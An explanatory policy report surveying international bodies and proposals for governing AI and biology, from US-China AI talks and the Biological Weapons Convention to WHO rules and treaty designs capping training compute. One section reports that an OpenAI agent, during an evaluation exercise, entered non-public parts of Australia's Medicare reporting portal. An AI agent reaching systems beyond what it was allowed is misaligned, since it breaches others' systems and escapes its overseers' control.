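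WAICO has a founding agreement but little else to judge it by. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to develop AI together and narrow the gap with richer ones. In August its headquarters were still "tentatively" in Shanghai, according to Tanner and colleagues. Experts at a discussion they organised noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and saw it as more display than commitment. Public descriptions of WAICO include no power to inspect laboratories, in China or elsewhere.

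The American counterpart, Pax Silica, is a coalition to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Ten new partners, including Germany and the EU, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Its declaration is nonbinding and covers supply chains, not the safety of models. After the US government informally delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

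### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The United States and China, which did not join the September statement described below, together hold about 90 percent of the computing power that the UN panel counted. An agreement between them could therefore achieve more than one among all the other countries. They had held one official round of AI talks before, in Geneva in May 2024, but announced no agreement.

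The United States and China discussed AI again at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)). Researchers at Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting had helped make AI diplomacy more practical. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

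Bessent credited the talks to the American lead. Before the next summit, however, Chinese state media and other Chinese commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reports. Each side could thus present the talks as a sign of its own country's strength. This may make it easier to begin a dialogue, but it does not help either government explain a concession at home.

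At trade talks in Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry later counted an exchange at the talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

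President Xi then made a three-day visit to Washington. The White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two results but used the term "artificial intelligence". Both governments expected another round by the end of November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported few breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

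The US and Chinese governments left the difficult questions for their November talks. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a Chinese negotiator who said there had been too little time to settle specifics. It lists what the next round would have to decide: which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, what information it must share, and what should happen if it does not report. A penalty for not reporting would go further than anything Washington has described.

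In New York on 10 November, Bessent set out the American agenda for the talks. He expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in control of the technology (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, the talks still had no date, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

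Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", but gives no terms. Trump objected to global rules, so he could have accepted a bilateral agreement, but with no published text, the report is weak evidence that he did.

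It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described it in the Chinese news outlet Caixin as scheduled for that month, and neither government appears to have published a result. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may have treated the leaders' conversation as a substitute. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

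### Twenty-two countries and a British compact

In September, just before the UN's annual gathering in New York, 22 countries called for AI to remain under human control. Executive Digest's *22 países querem inteligência artificial ‘sob controlo humano’* (2026) reports that the EU supported the call but the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, did not join. The signatories want common standards and more transparency, including shared information about serious security incidents.

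The signatories' statement is soft law. According to the UN panel's figures, they together have at most about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so they could keep every promise in the statement without affecting most frontier training. They have influence as customers, particularly if the EU uses its power to order models off its market.

Britain hopes to bring in the countries that stayed out. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to broker a worldwide agreement. He said Britain's good relations with the EU, the United States and China made it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact, in a statement from his office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It would cover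 human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 has an advantage over the September group because both the United States and China belong to it. But its leaders normally work by consensus, and their declarations are not binding. Trump has called warnings of existential danger from AI a "HOAX" and opposes global regulation, so Burnham may have to choose between a vague text that the United States can sign and a firmer one that it will not. Chatham House found that many governments have moved away from strict rules and towards deals with the United States or China, which suggests that Britain will find limited support for the firmer text.

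Burnham could still get something useful from a modest G20 text. It would be hard to persuade a reluctant American president to accept independent checks, but a promise to disclose incidents would extend to the rest of the G20 what the United States has already offered China.

### An American agent in an Australian portal

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which covers Australia's public health insurance. The Australian government did not learn of the intrusion until September. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

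The delay may include time before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done, but no international agreement on AI required the company to tell Australia once it noticed. California's reporting law probably did not apply either, because nobody was hurt. Even if it had, the report would have gone to an office in California.

None of the bodies above would have filled the gap. Australia and the United States both belong to the network of institutes, but its members share testing methods, not news of break-ins. The Council of Europe convention sets no deadline for warning a foreign government. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but it relies mainly on press reports, so it could not have warned Australia before journalists knew.

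Australia needed a company with a duty to report by a deadline, and an official in Canberra responsible for receiving the warning. It also needed access to the agent's records to check OpenAI's account of what the agent had reached. Australian police can investigate a computer intrusion under Australian law, but the best evidence was on an American company's systems, and they would need help from that company or the US government to get it.

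Even if the portal had been Chinese, the new channel between Washington and Beijing would have helped less than it seems. The US government can pass on a warning only if it knows about the incident, and no federal law requires a developer to report it. Chinese officials might detect the intrusion first and see only an American program inside a government database. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warns that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An alert that arrived three months later would be too late to prevent that mistake.

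### The four tasks

Measured against the four tasks of oversight, the international bodies have done most on rules and nothing on penalties.

| Body | Makes rules | Knows who does the work | Checks compliance | Penalises violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | No | Only from existing research | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No | No |
| Summits and G7 | Voluntary pledges | Companies' voluntary reports | No | No |
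| Network of institutes | Shared testing methods | Through voluntary access | Members test models, but enforce no common limit | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding principles with wide exemptions | No | Governments' own reports | No |
| WAICO | None known for developers | No | No | No |
| US–China dialogue and channel | None published | Alerts, with no agreed threshold | No | No |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Planned principles | Planned disclosure | Planned independent checks | None announced |

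These bodies lack penalties partly because governments that joined to avoid being punished would probably leave if penalties were introduced. The capacity for checking is better than the table suggests, because British and American testers already know how to examine a frontier model and mainly lack the right to require an examination. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the United States and China could begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, although he expects distrust to slow even those.

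The easiest improvement would be to share more information about incidents. EU and state laws already require developers to report some incidents, and governments could agree to pass those reports to any affected country without creating a new organisation. This would have helped Australia in June only if the reporting laws also covered break-ins that injure nobody.

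## What international bodies for biology can do today

Almost every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a binding treaty that bans biological weapons. AI has no binding treaty with such wide membership. The World Health Organization (WHO) also collects warnings of outbreaks, and the United Nations can investigate an alleged biological attack. But a laboratory that has an accident during lawful research answers almost entirely to its own government. The main exception is research on live smallpox virus, which WHO reviews and inspects with the consent of the two countries that hold the virus.

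### A ban on purposes

The BWC has 189 member states, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). They promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them. The treaty does not list forbidden agents or experiments. It allows a laboratory to keep anthrax for testing a vaccine but not for filling a bomb.

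The negotiators made purpose the test because peaceful and hostile work can use the same organisms and equipment. The ban covers agents of any origin, so it applied to synthetic viruses before anyone could make one. However, outsiders cannot see the purpose of the work. The ban also doesn't mention research, so a scientist who makes a pathogen more dangerous for a peaceful purpose does not break the treaty, even if the precautions are poor.

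A government that suspects another of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention can call a meeting of the treaty's members or complain to the UN Security Council, but neither route has settled much. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft, and the members who examined the evidence could not reach a firm conclusion. In 2022 Russia tried both routes with its claims of biological weapons work at laboratories in Ukraine. The members' meeting ended without agreement, and in the Security Council only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation.

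### Four officials in Geneva

The BWC has no agency of its own. A UN office called the Implementation Support Unit organises its meetings and collects its paperwork. The office began in 2006 with three staff, and members later added a fourth post that lasts only until 2027, according to the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The table compares the unit with the agencies for chemical weapons and nuclear material, using approximate figures.

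| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Own inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC support unit | 4 | $2 million, including the treaty's meetings | No |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | 500 | More than €80 million | Yes |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | 2,500 | More than €400 million | Yes |

The nuclear agency also promotes nuclear medicine and power, so only part of its budget pays for inspections. The chemical weapons agency is the fairer comparison, with more than 100 employees for each one at the BWC office.

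Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged information every year since 1986 on their biodefence programmes and maximum-containment laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group. Only a little over half now submit the forms, and nobody checks the information in them. The treaty also has no permanent scientific body. Its members are still negotiating over one, while the UN already has a 40-member scientific panel on AI.

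### The protocol that failed in 2001

Governments began negotiating a binding protocol to the BWC in 1995, and by 2001 the chair had produced a full draft. Under it, members would declare relevant sites, inspectors would visit some of them, and a member could ask for an investigation if it suspected a violation.

The United States rejected the draft biological weapons protocol on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the text would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. USINFO, the US government's information service, published the speech as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

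Mahley complained that inspections would be both too weak and too intrusive. According to the Arms Control Association, he said they had "almost no chance" of finding anything useful at suspect sites abroad, and that a cheat could hide work in places nobody had to declare. Yet the same visits might expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. The two objections are compatible, since only an honest government would open its laboratories. Mahley also accused other countries of using the talks to undermine the Australia Group, an informal club of governments that coordinate their export controls.

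Most of the other negotiators thought the draft was good enough. Speakers for more than 50 states had opened the session earlier that week (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002, *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*). Supporters replied that inspections could be useful without finding a hidden weapon, because a government that could no longer be sure of keeping a programme secret might decide not to start one. They also thought the draft protected legitimate secrets well enough, and pointed out that the United States had agreed to the negotiating mandate in 1994.

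The United States refused to continue with any version of the protocol, a decision that *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) called a "double rejection". The talks collapsed in the early hours of 18 August, after more than six years (Rissanen, *A Turning Point to Nowhere*, 2001). They might have failed even if the United States had stayed. Some American analysts argued that a few governments were holding out for terms that would have weakened the treaty, and that the United States and its allies would eventually have had to accept those terms or leave the talks.

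*Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) reports that American officials promised to look for other ways to enforce the BWC. For the next two decades, the BWC's members met regularly but did not negotiate on verification.

### A bargain over science and aid

In 2022 the members set up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty. It covers seven areas: cooperation and assistance, science and technology, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for a country under biological attack, and the treaty's organisation and finances. The group works by consensus, so any member can block its report.

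Its most advanced proposals are for two new mechanisms. Under the first, scientists serving in a personal capacity would review new technology and report to members every year. The second would help poorer countries with laboratories, training and disease surveillance, through a steering group and a trust fund. Delegates treat the two as a package. They have reordered paragraphs so that the two texts mirror each other, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, who has covered the treaty's meetings since 2006. The 2025 draft would increase the support unit's staff from four to seven so that it could run both mechanisms.

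Verification would take much longer. The draft proposes only a second working group, which would study declarations, on-site checks, investigations and perhaps a new agency. The group would report to the review conference expected in 2032, so the BWC would not have inspections until at least 57 years after it took effect.

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". The United States had not followed it up by December, according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). Fluegel found that experts disagreed about how useful AI would be, but that none expected it to solve the problem alone. Some doubt that real verification is possible. In August 2026, American delegates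 were still questioning references to "legally-binding" measures.

### Who may refuse to sell a fermenter

The hardest dispute in the Working Group is about exports. The BWC forbids members from helping anyone make biological weapons, but also promises them the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful use. A fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, can serve either purpose. Exporting countries want to keep the final decision on whether to sell one. Some importing countries want a way to challenge refusals, which they regard as a form of economic sanction.

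NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls as still deeply contested after the August session. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, India had brought the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany together with Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China, and they had provisionally agreed on some compromise wording. Back in the full meeting, delegates could not settle whether an advisory group "may", "should" or "will" report on cooperation.

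The importing countries' complaint is reasonable, because a refused licence can delay a vaccine factory and the exporting country does not have to prove that the buyer is suspect. But a right to appeal refusals would be dangerous if it forced governments to reveal intelligence or approve sales they distrusted. The dispute also added to the ill will at the 2001 talks, and 25 years later the members have still not found a compromise.

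Member states also disagree about funding. In August the United States opposed letting the trust fund accept contributions from donors that are not member states, such as the EU. According to Guthrie, the United States did not explain its concerns clearly. The Netherlands warned that it would probably not contribute on its own if the EU could not.

### Five days in December

By December 2025 delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report, according to CBW Events. In February 2026 Russia called the discussion merely a "first reading", although the group was in its fourth year (CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026)). By the end of August delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, at least provisionally. That figure overstates their progress, because the remaining passages include the ones on exports, donors and whether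 the new bodies must also decide by consensus. Agreement on each paragraph also lapses if members reject the whole report.

The group's last session opened on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree that week so the 2027 Review Conference could adopt the report, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

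If the talks fail, the members may not try again soon. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for four more years of talks, and reports that some delegates are already wondering about another forum. One candidate is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The protocol contains no commitment to peaceful cooperation, so members could discuss investigations without also settling the dispute over exports.

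### What WHO can ask of governments

WHO deals with outbreaks whatever their cause. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states and territories, a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event might become an international emergency. Governments must report even a single case of a few diseases, including SARS and new types of human influenza. WHO can also act on reports from journalists or doctors and ask the government to confirm them. It cannot send inspectors without the government's permission, and it cannot punish a government for failing to report.

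WHO's main publication on laboratory safety, the *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, is advisory. Now in its fourth edition, it recommends that laboratories match their precautions to the risks of each procedure. WHO also issued guidance on dual-use research in 2022. Many countries without detailed rules of their own borrow from these texts, but WHO does not check whether laboratories follow them.

The controls on smallpox are the closest that either biology or AI has come to international licensing of research. After doctors eradicated the disease, governments agreed to keep the live virus at only two sites, one in Atlanta and one in Koltsovo, Russia. A WHO committee reviews proposed research with the virus, and WHO teams inspect both sites. This arrangement works partly because there are only two laboratories and both host governments accepted it. It did not cover the synthesis of horsepox because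 horsepox is a different virus.

### A pandemic treaty without its annex

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after three years of talks prompted by COVID-19. It covers pandemic preparation, including prevention, research and fairer access to medical products. It mentions managing laboratory risks but leaves the measures to each government, and it gives WHO no power to change national laws or order lockdowns.

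WHO's pandemic agreement cannot open for signature until member states finish an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens in return for fairer access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from this material. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make a fifth of their output available to WHO and donate at least half of that share.

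WHO members missed their first deadline, in May 2026, for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). In November they renewed their commitment to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Many developing countries want firm obligations on companies before sharing samples, because they shared data during COVID-19 and then waited for vaccines. Countries with large drug industries fear that heavy conditions would slow research.

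The annex is about fairness and speed more than safety. It could slightly increase the risk of accidents, because faster sharing would put samples in more laboratories. Members could reduce that risk by setting safety conditions for the laboratories that receive the samples.

### WHO without the United States

The United States, which had been WHO's largest donor, left the organization in January 2026. WHO has cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. A smaller staff will probably have less time for advisory work on laboratories, because that work rarely seems urgent before an accident.

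It is unclear whether the older version of the health regulations still binds the United States, which has left WHO and rejected the latest amendments in 2025. American officials can still report an outbreak to WHO, but other governments can be less sure that they will. The country with nearly half of the world's BSL-3 laboratories, by Muluneh's count, therefore has a weaker link to the main international warning system. WHO's inspections in Atlanta now depend on the US government's goodwill.

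The United States also stayed out of the Pandemic Agreement and has instead sought access to pathogen samples through bilateral health deals. These deals may give poorer countries less reason to wait for the annex.

### Terrorists and alleged attacks

Two UN instruments cover gaps in the BWC. The first, Security Council Resolution 1540, was adopted in 2004 and binds every UN member, including those outside the treaty. It requires governments to prohibit terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to secure related materials. The duty to secure materials extends to lawful laboratories because their own staff could misuse them. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence institute sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

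A Security Council committee reads governments' reports on their laws and helps arrange assistance. It has a small group of experts but no inspectors, so a country can report a good law and enforce it badly with little risk of discovery. The resolution also covers security rather than safety, so a laboratory with strong locks could satisfy it even if its staff were careless.

Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. The Secretary-General can then assemble a team from experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. In 2013, such a team confirmed that the nerve agent sarin had been used in Syria. No such team has yet investigated an alleged biological attack. The team would need the host government's cooperation to enter the country, and it could investigate only an alleged attack, not a suspected weapons programme.

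### Who would oversee an accident

None of the many international institutions for biology oversees laboratory accidents. A technician at a lawful laboratory could catch an altered virus from an experiment and board a flight before feeling ill.

| Instrument | Before the accident | After it |
|---|---|---|
| BWC | Nothing, because the purpose is peaceful | Members may ask questions |
| WHO biosafety guidance | Advice | Advice |
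| International Health Regulations | A general duty to prepare for emergencies | Notice within 24 hours if the infection could become an international emergency |
| Resolution 1540 | Security against theft | Nothing, unless someone stole the virus |
| Secretary-General's mechanism | Nothing | Nothing, unless a state alleges an attack |
| Pandemic Agreement | Not in force | Not in force |

The claim is right about prevention. Outside smallpox research, no international body would have reviewed the experiment, inspected the room or known that the project existed. The claim is too strong about the response, because the International Health Regulations require governments to report an escaped virus just as they would a natural one. But that duty starts only when the government learns of the infection and judges it serious, and officials who expect blame have a reason to delay that judgment.

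Outsiders can investigate a suspected laboratory accident only if the host government lets them. When a student caught SARS in a Singapore laboratory in 2003, the government invited a panel that included foreign experts, which found poor safety practices. China has been much less open about Wuhan. In June 2025 WHO's advisory group on the origins of COVID-19 said the available evidence favoured a natural origin. The group said it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information it had requested, and it could only repeat the request.

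### Fifty years without inspections

Biological weapons have not spread as many people feared they would when the BWC entered into force in 1975. Guthrie gives the treaty much of the credit. No government now admits to having such weapons or claims a right to them, and any that wanted them would have to work in secret, which makes it harder to recruit scientists and train an army. The treaty's effect is uncertain, however, because the United States and Britain had given up their weapons before it existed, and armies have often found germs too slow and unpredictable to be useful.

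The BWC has done much worse at catching violations. Its own procedures did not uncover the Soviet, South African or Iraqi biological weapons programmes. A defector exposed the Soviet programme. South Africa, a member since 1975, ran a secret programme in the 1980s that became widely known only after apartheid ended. Iraq had signed the treaty but not ratified it when it built biological weapons. UN inspectors exposed that programme in the 1990s, using powers that the Security Council had imposed after Iraq lost a war.

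Governments adopted the ban first and left verification for later, which made the ban easier to agree on. But changes require consensus, so a member that opposes inspections can block them and still keep the benefits of membership. An AI treaty that also postponed verification could face the same problem, and its members would probably have less time to fix it, because the models it covered would change long before its first review conference.

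## Proposals for new international institutions

Researchers have proposed dozens of new international bodies for AI and a smaller number for biology. Some would have the inspectors and penalties that the BWC lacks. So far governments have adopted only the mildest of the AI proposals, a scientific panel. The designs that would do most to limit risky work need the consent of the United States and China, which would have to give up the most.

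*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. A commission would assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. A governance organisation would set standards and might check whether countries follow them. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would buy or build advanced models and widen access to them, and a safety project would bring researchers together to make models more reliable. Five of the 11 co-authors had ties to Google DeepMind or OpenAI, but the paper openly discusses the weaknesses of all four proposals and does not claim that any is the best option.

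*International AI Institutions*, a review by the research group Institute for Law and AI, sorts 49 proposals into seven types: bodies that assess science, seek political agreement, coordinate rules, enforce limits, respond to emergencies, do joint research or share benefits. Bodies that enforce limits are especially popular, and many proposals for them use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model.

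### A scientific panel

The UN's 40-member panel already does much of what supporters of a scientific body wanted. Many of them had in mind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose member governments approve its main summaries line by line. This procedure gives the text authority but also lets a government weaken a sentence it dislikes.

Ho and colleagues warn that there is far less research on the risks of advanced AI than on climate change. One recent climate assessment, by 234 scientists from 66 countries, drew on 14,000 papers. Critics cited by the Institute for Law and AI add that climate scientists had carried out international assessments for almost two decades before governments created the climate panel. Climate scientists can also measure the atmosphere themselves, whereas AI researchers often need data that only companies have.

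Some proposals would give a panel more information. One group suggested a "Global AI Observatory" that would keep a standard database of incidents and a register of important AI systems. Another suggested a full assessment every three years, with quicker reports on urgent questions. The tasks AI agents can handle would grow about 35-fold in three years at the slower of the two growth rates the UN panel reported, so governments would have to rely mostly on the quicker reports.

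### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave national regulators to oversee companies. It would agree on minimum standards with those regulators, then check whether each country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

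The standards might require a licence for any model trained with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Large AI companies and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need licences too.

Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and the United States can bar airlines from a country that falls short. Trager and colleagues note that aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft presumably explain much of this improvement. They also cite a more relevant study, which found that treaties with trade provisions are more likely to achieve their aims.

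Governments usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a violator. To prevent this, the organisation could certify only countries that apply the trade limits, so a country that kept trading with a violator would lose its own certificate. However, if one large market left, other countries might follow.

Because each country would inspect its own companies, foreign officials would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. Countries without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. But to set good standards, the organisation's staff might still need to understand the latest training methods, which the leading countries may refuse to share.

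Trager and colleagues leave the voting rules open. They mention votes weighted by the size of a country's economy, permanent seats for some countries, and consensus. They want a board that includes technical experts, civil society, and countries with and without frontier developers. The organisation could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit, or a partnership between governments and companies.

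The plan would work best against a small country that tried to attract developers with loose rules, and much less well against the United States. If it stayed out, other countries would have to stop buying American AI or give up the rule, and most would probably give up the rule. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could shield a project by putting it under military control.

### Inspectors on the nuclear model

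In 2023, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders proposed an international authority for superintelligence that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy them. Other versions in the Institute for Law and AI's review differ mainly in how much power the agency would have. Chesterman's agency would set safety standards, trace who was responsible for a "rogue" system and warn governments of emergencies. In Gutierrez's version, governments would vote by supermajority, so no single country could block a decision. The agency's staff could issue "red notices" about dangerous systems, and developers could contest them before an arbitration board.

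The IAEA is an awkward model for an AI inspectorate. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspectors verify the declarations of countries that do not have nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the countries most advanced in AI, because the most dangerous models would be there.

Trager and colleagues add that the nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, whereas the interests of the leading AI countries differ more. A government might use inspections to learn a rival's methods, as some governments are believed to have done through the IAEA. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could veto any penalty.

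The two countries share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and small states. If they first agreed on limits for themselves, an inspectorate could apply those limits to everyone else. This would resemble the nuclear arrangement, and other countries would probably resent it for the same reason.

### A shared laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for joint research. Its members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote. The safety project that Ho and colleagues describe would give researchers from many countries large amounts of computing power and access to leading models. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it, and membership to widen later.

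Safety research can benefit every developer, so each has a reason to spend less on it than they would collectively want. A shared budget would help. But companies would be reluctant to give researchers full access to a model, because the researchers could copy it. Some tests need only online access, though studying a model's inner workings requires its weights. Ho and colleagues think an older model might often be good enough for that.

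The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers work for both the project and a company, but Bengio, a co-author, has since urged safety-minded staff to leave those companies. The larger limitation is that developers would not have to slow down or use any safer methods the joint laboratory developed.

### One laboratory and a ban on the rest

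Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a shared laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member countries would ban all other training above a set amount of computation, perhaps 10^24 operations, and cloud-computing companies would enforce the limit. Narrow systems, such as those that analyse medical images, could continue.

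MAGIC would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. It would build more capable models only if it succeeded. Its first products would probably be scientific results, which it could give to every member at little cost. *Taking control* (2023) recommends the same institution, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty for the ban.

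Having only one laboratory would end the race between laboratories but leave the world dependent on that laboratory's judgement. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than several independent teams. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though more sites would be harder to secure.

Supporters of MAGIC cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak to build the first atomic bombs, as evidence that a huge programme can keep its secrets. But Soviet spies inside the project passed on details of the bomb's design, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. MAGIC would attract at least as much espionage, and it would employ scientists from rival countries.

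Member states would support MAGIC collectively, but Hausenloy and colleagues give no budget or voting rules and set political feasibility aside. *Taking control* presents the institution as a form of democratic oversight. Whether it was democratic would depend heavily on who could vote, and on what. A similar plan failed over such questions in 1946, when the United States proposed an Atomic Development Authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union objected that the Americans would keep their bombs until the system was running and that no country could veto punishments.

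### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, thinks nobody, including an international laboratory, yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but people could keep using today's models.

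The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would face no controls. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach the 10^24 limit, so one small hidden cluster could not break the ban quickly.

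Better algorithms reduce the computation a model needs, so limits on computation would not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the 10^24 limit in a little over four years. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable. This is probably its most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say they would rather not restrict research at all.

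An Executive Council would run the agreement and pay for it. The United States and China would be its first members, and others could join later. Every decision would need consensus, and each member could veto the technical staff's decisions. The director-general could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

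Under these rules, a country acting alone could not relax the ban and could tighten it only temporarily. If researchers found better algorithms despite the restrictions, the same limit would allow more capable models each year. A government that wanted a weaker ban could then get one by repeatedly refusing to update the limit.

The plan would put heavy pressure on other countries. Those that stayed out could not get AI chips, and members could impose sanctions or take stronger action to disrupt a project. Countries that joined would follow limits set by two governments and would have no vote unless the Council admitted them.

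Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful technology, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets. They think it is justified because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is a thousand times lower, or that AI could soon make safety research much faster, will think the treaty gives up too much. To the point about faster research, Scher and colleagues reply that early AI systems doing this work might be untrustworthy themselves, or unable to solve the problem in time.

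They concede that the political will does not exist yet and suggest starting with measures that build trust. The new channel between Washington and Beijing could be one, but the later steps are unlikely for now because President Trump objects to global rules.

### Proposals for biology

NTI made two of the main proposals for biology, and one has been carried out. It spent several years preparing the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which opened in Geneva in 2024. IBBIS is an independent, donor-funded foundation that gives DNA suppliers free screening software and works on common standards. This helps small suppliers most, because they can least afford to develop their own checks. IBBIS could start without the consent of 189 governments, but it cannot compel suppliers to screen.

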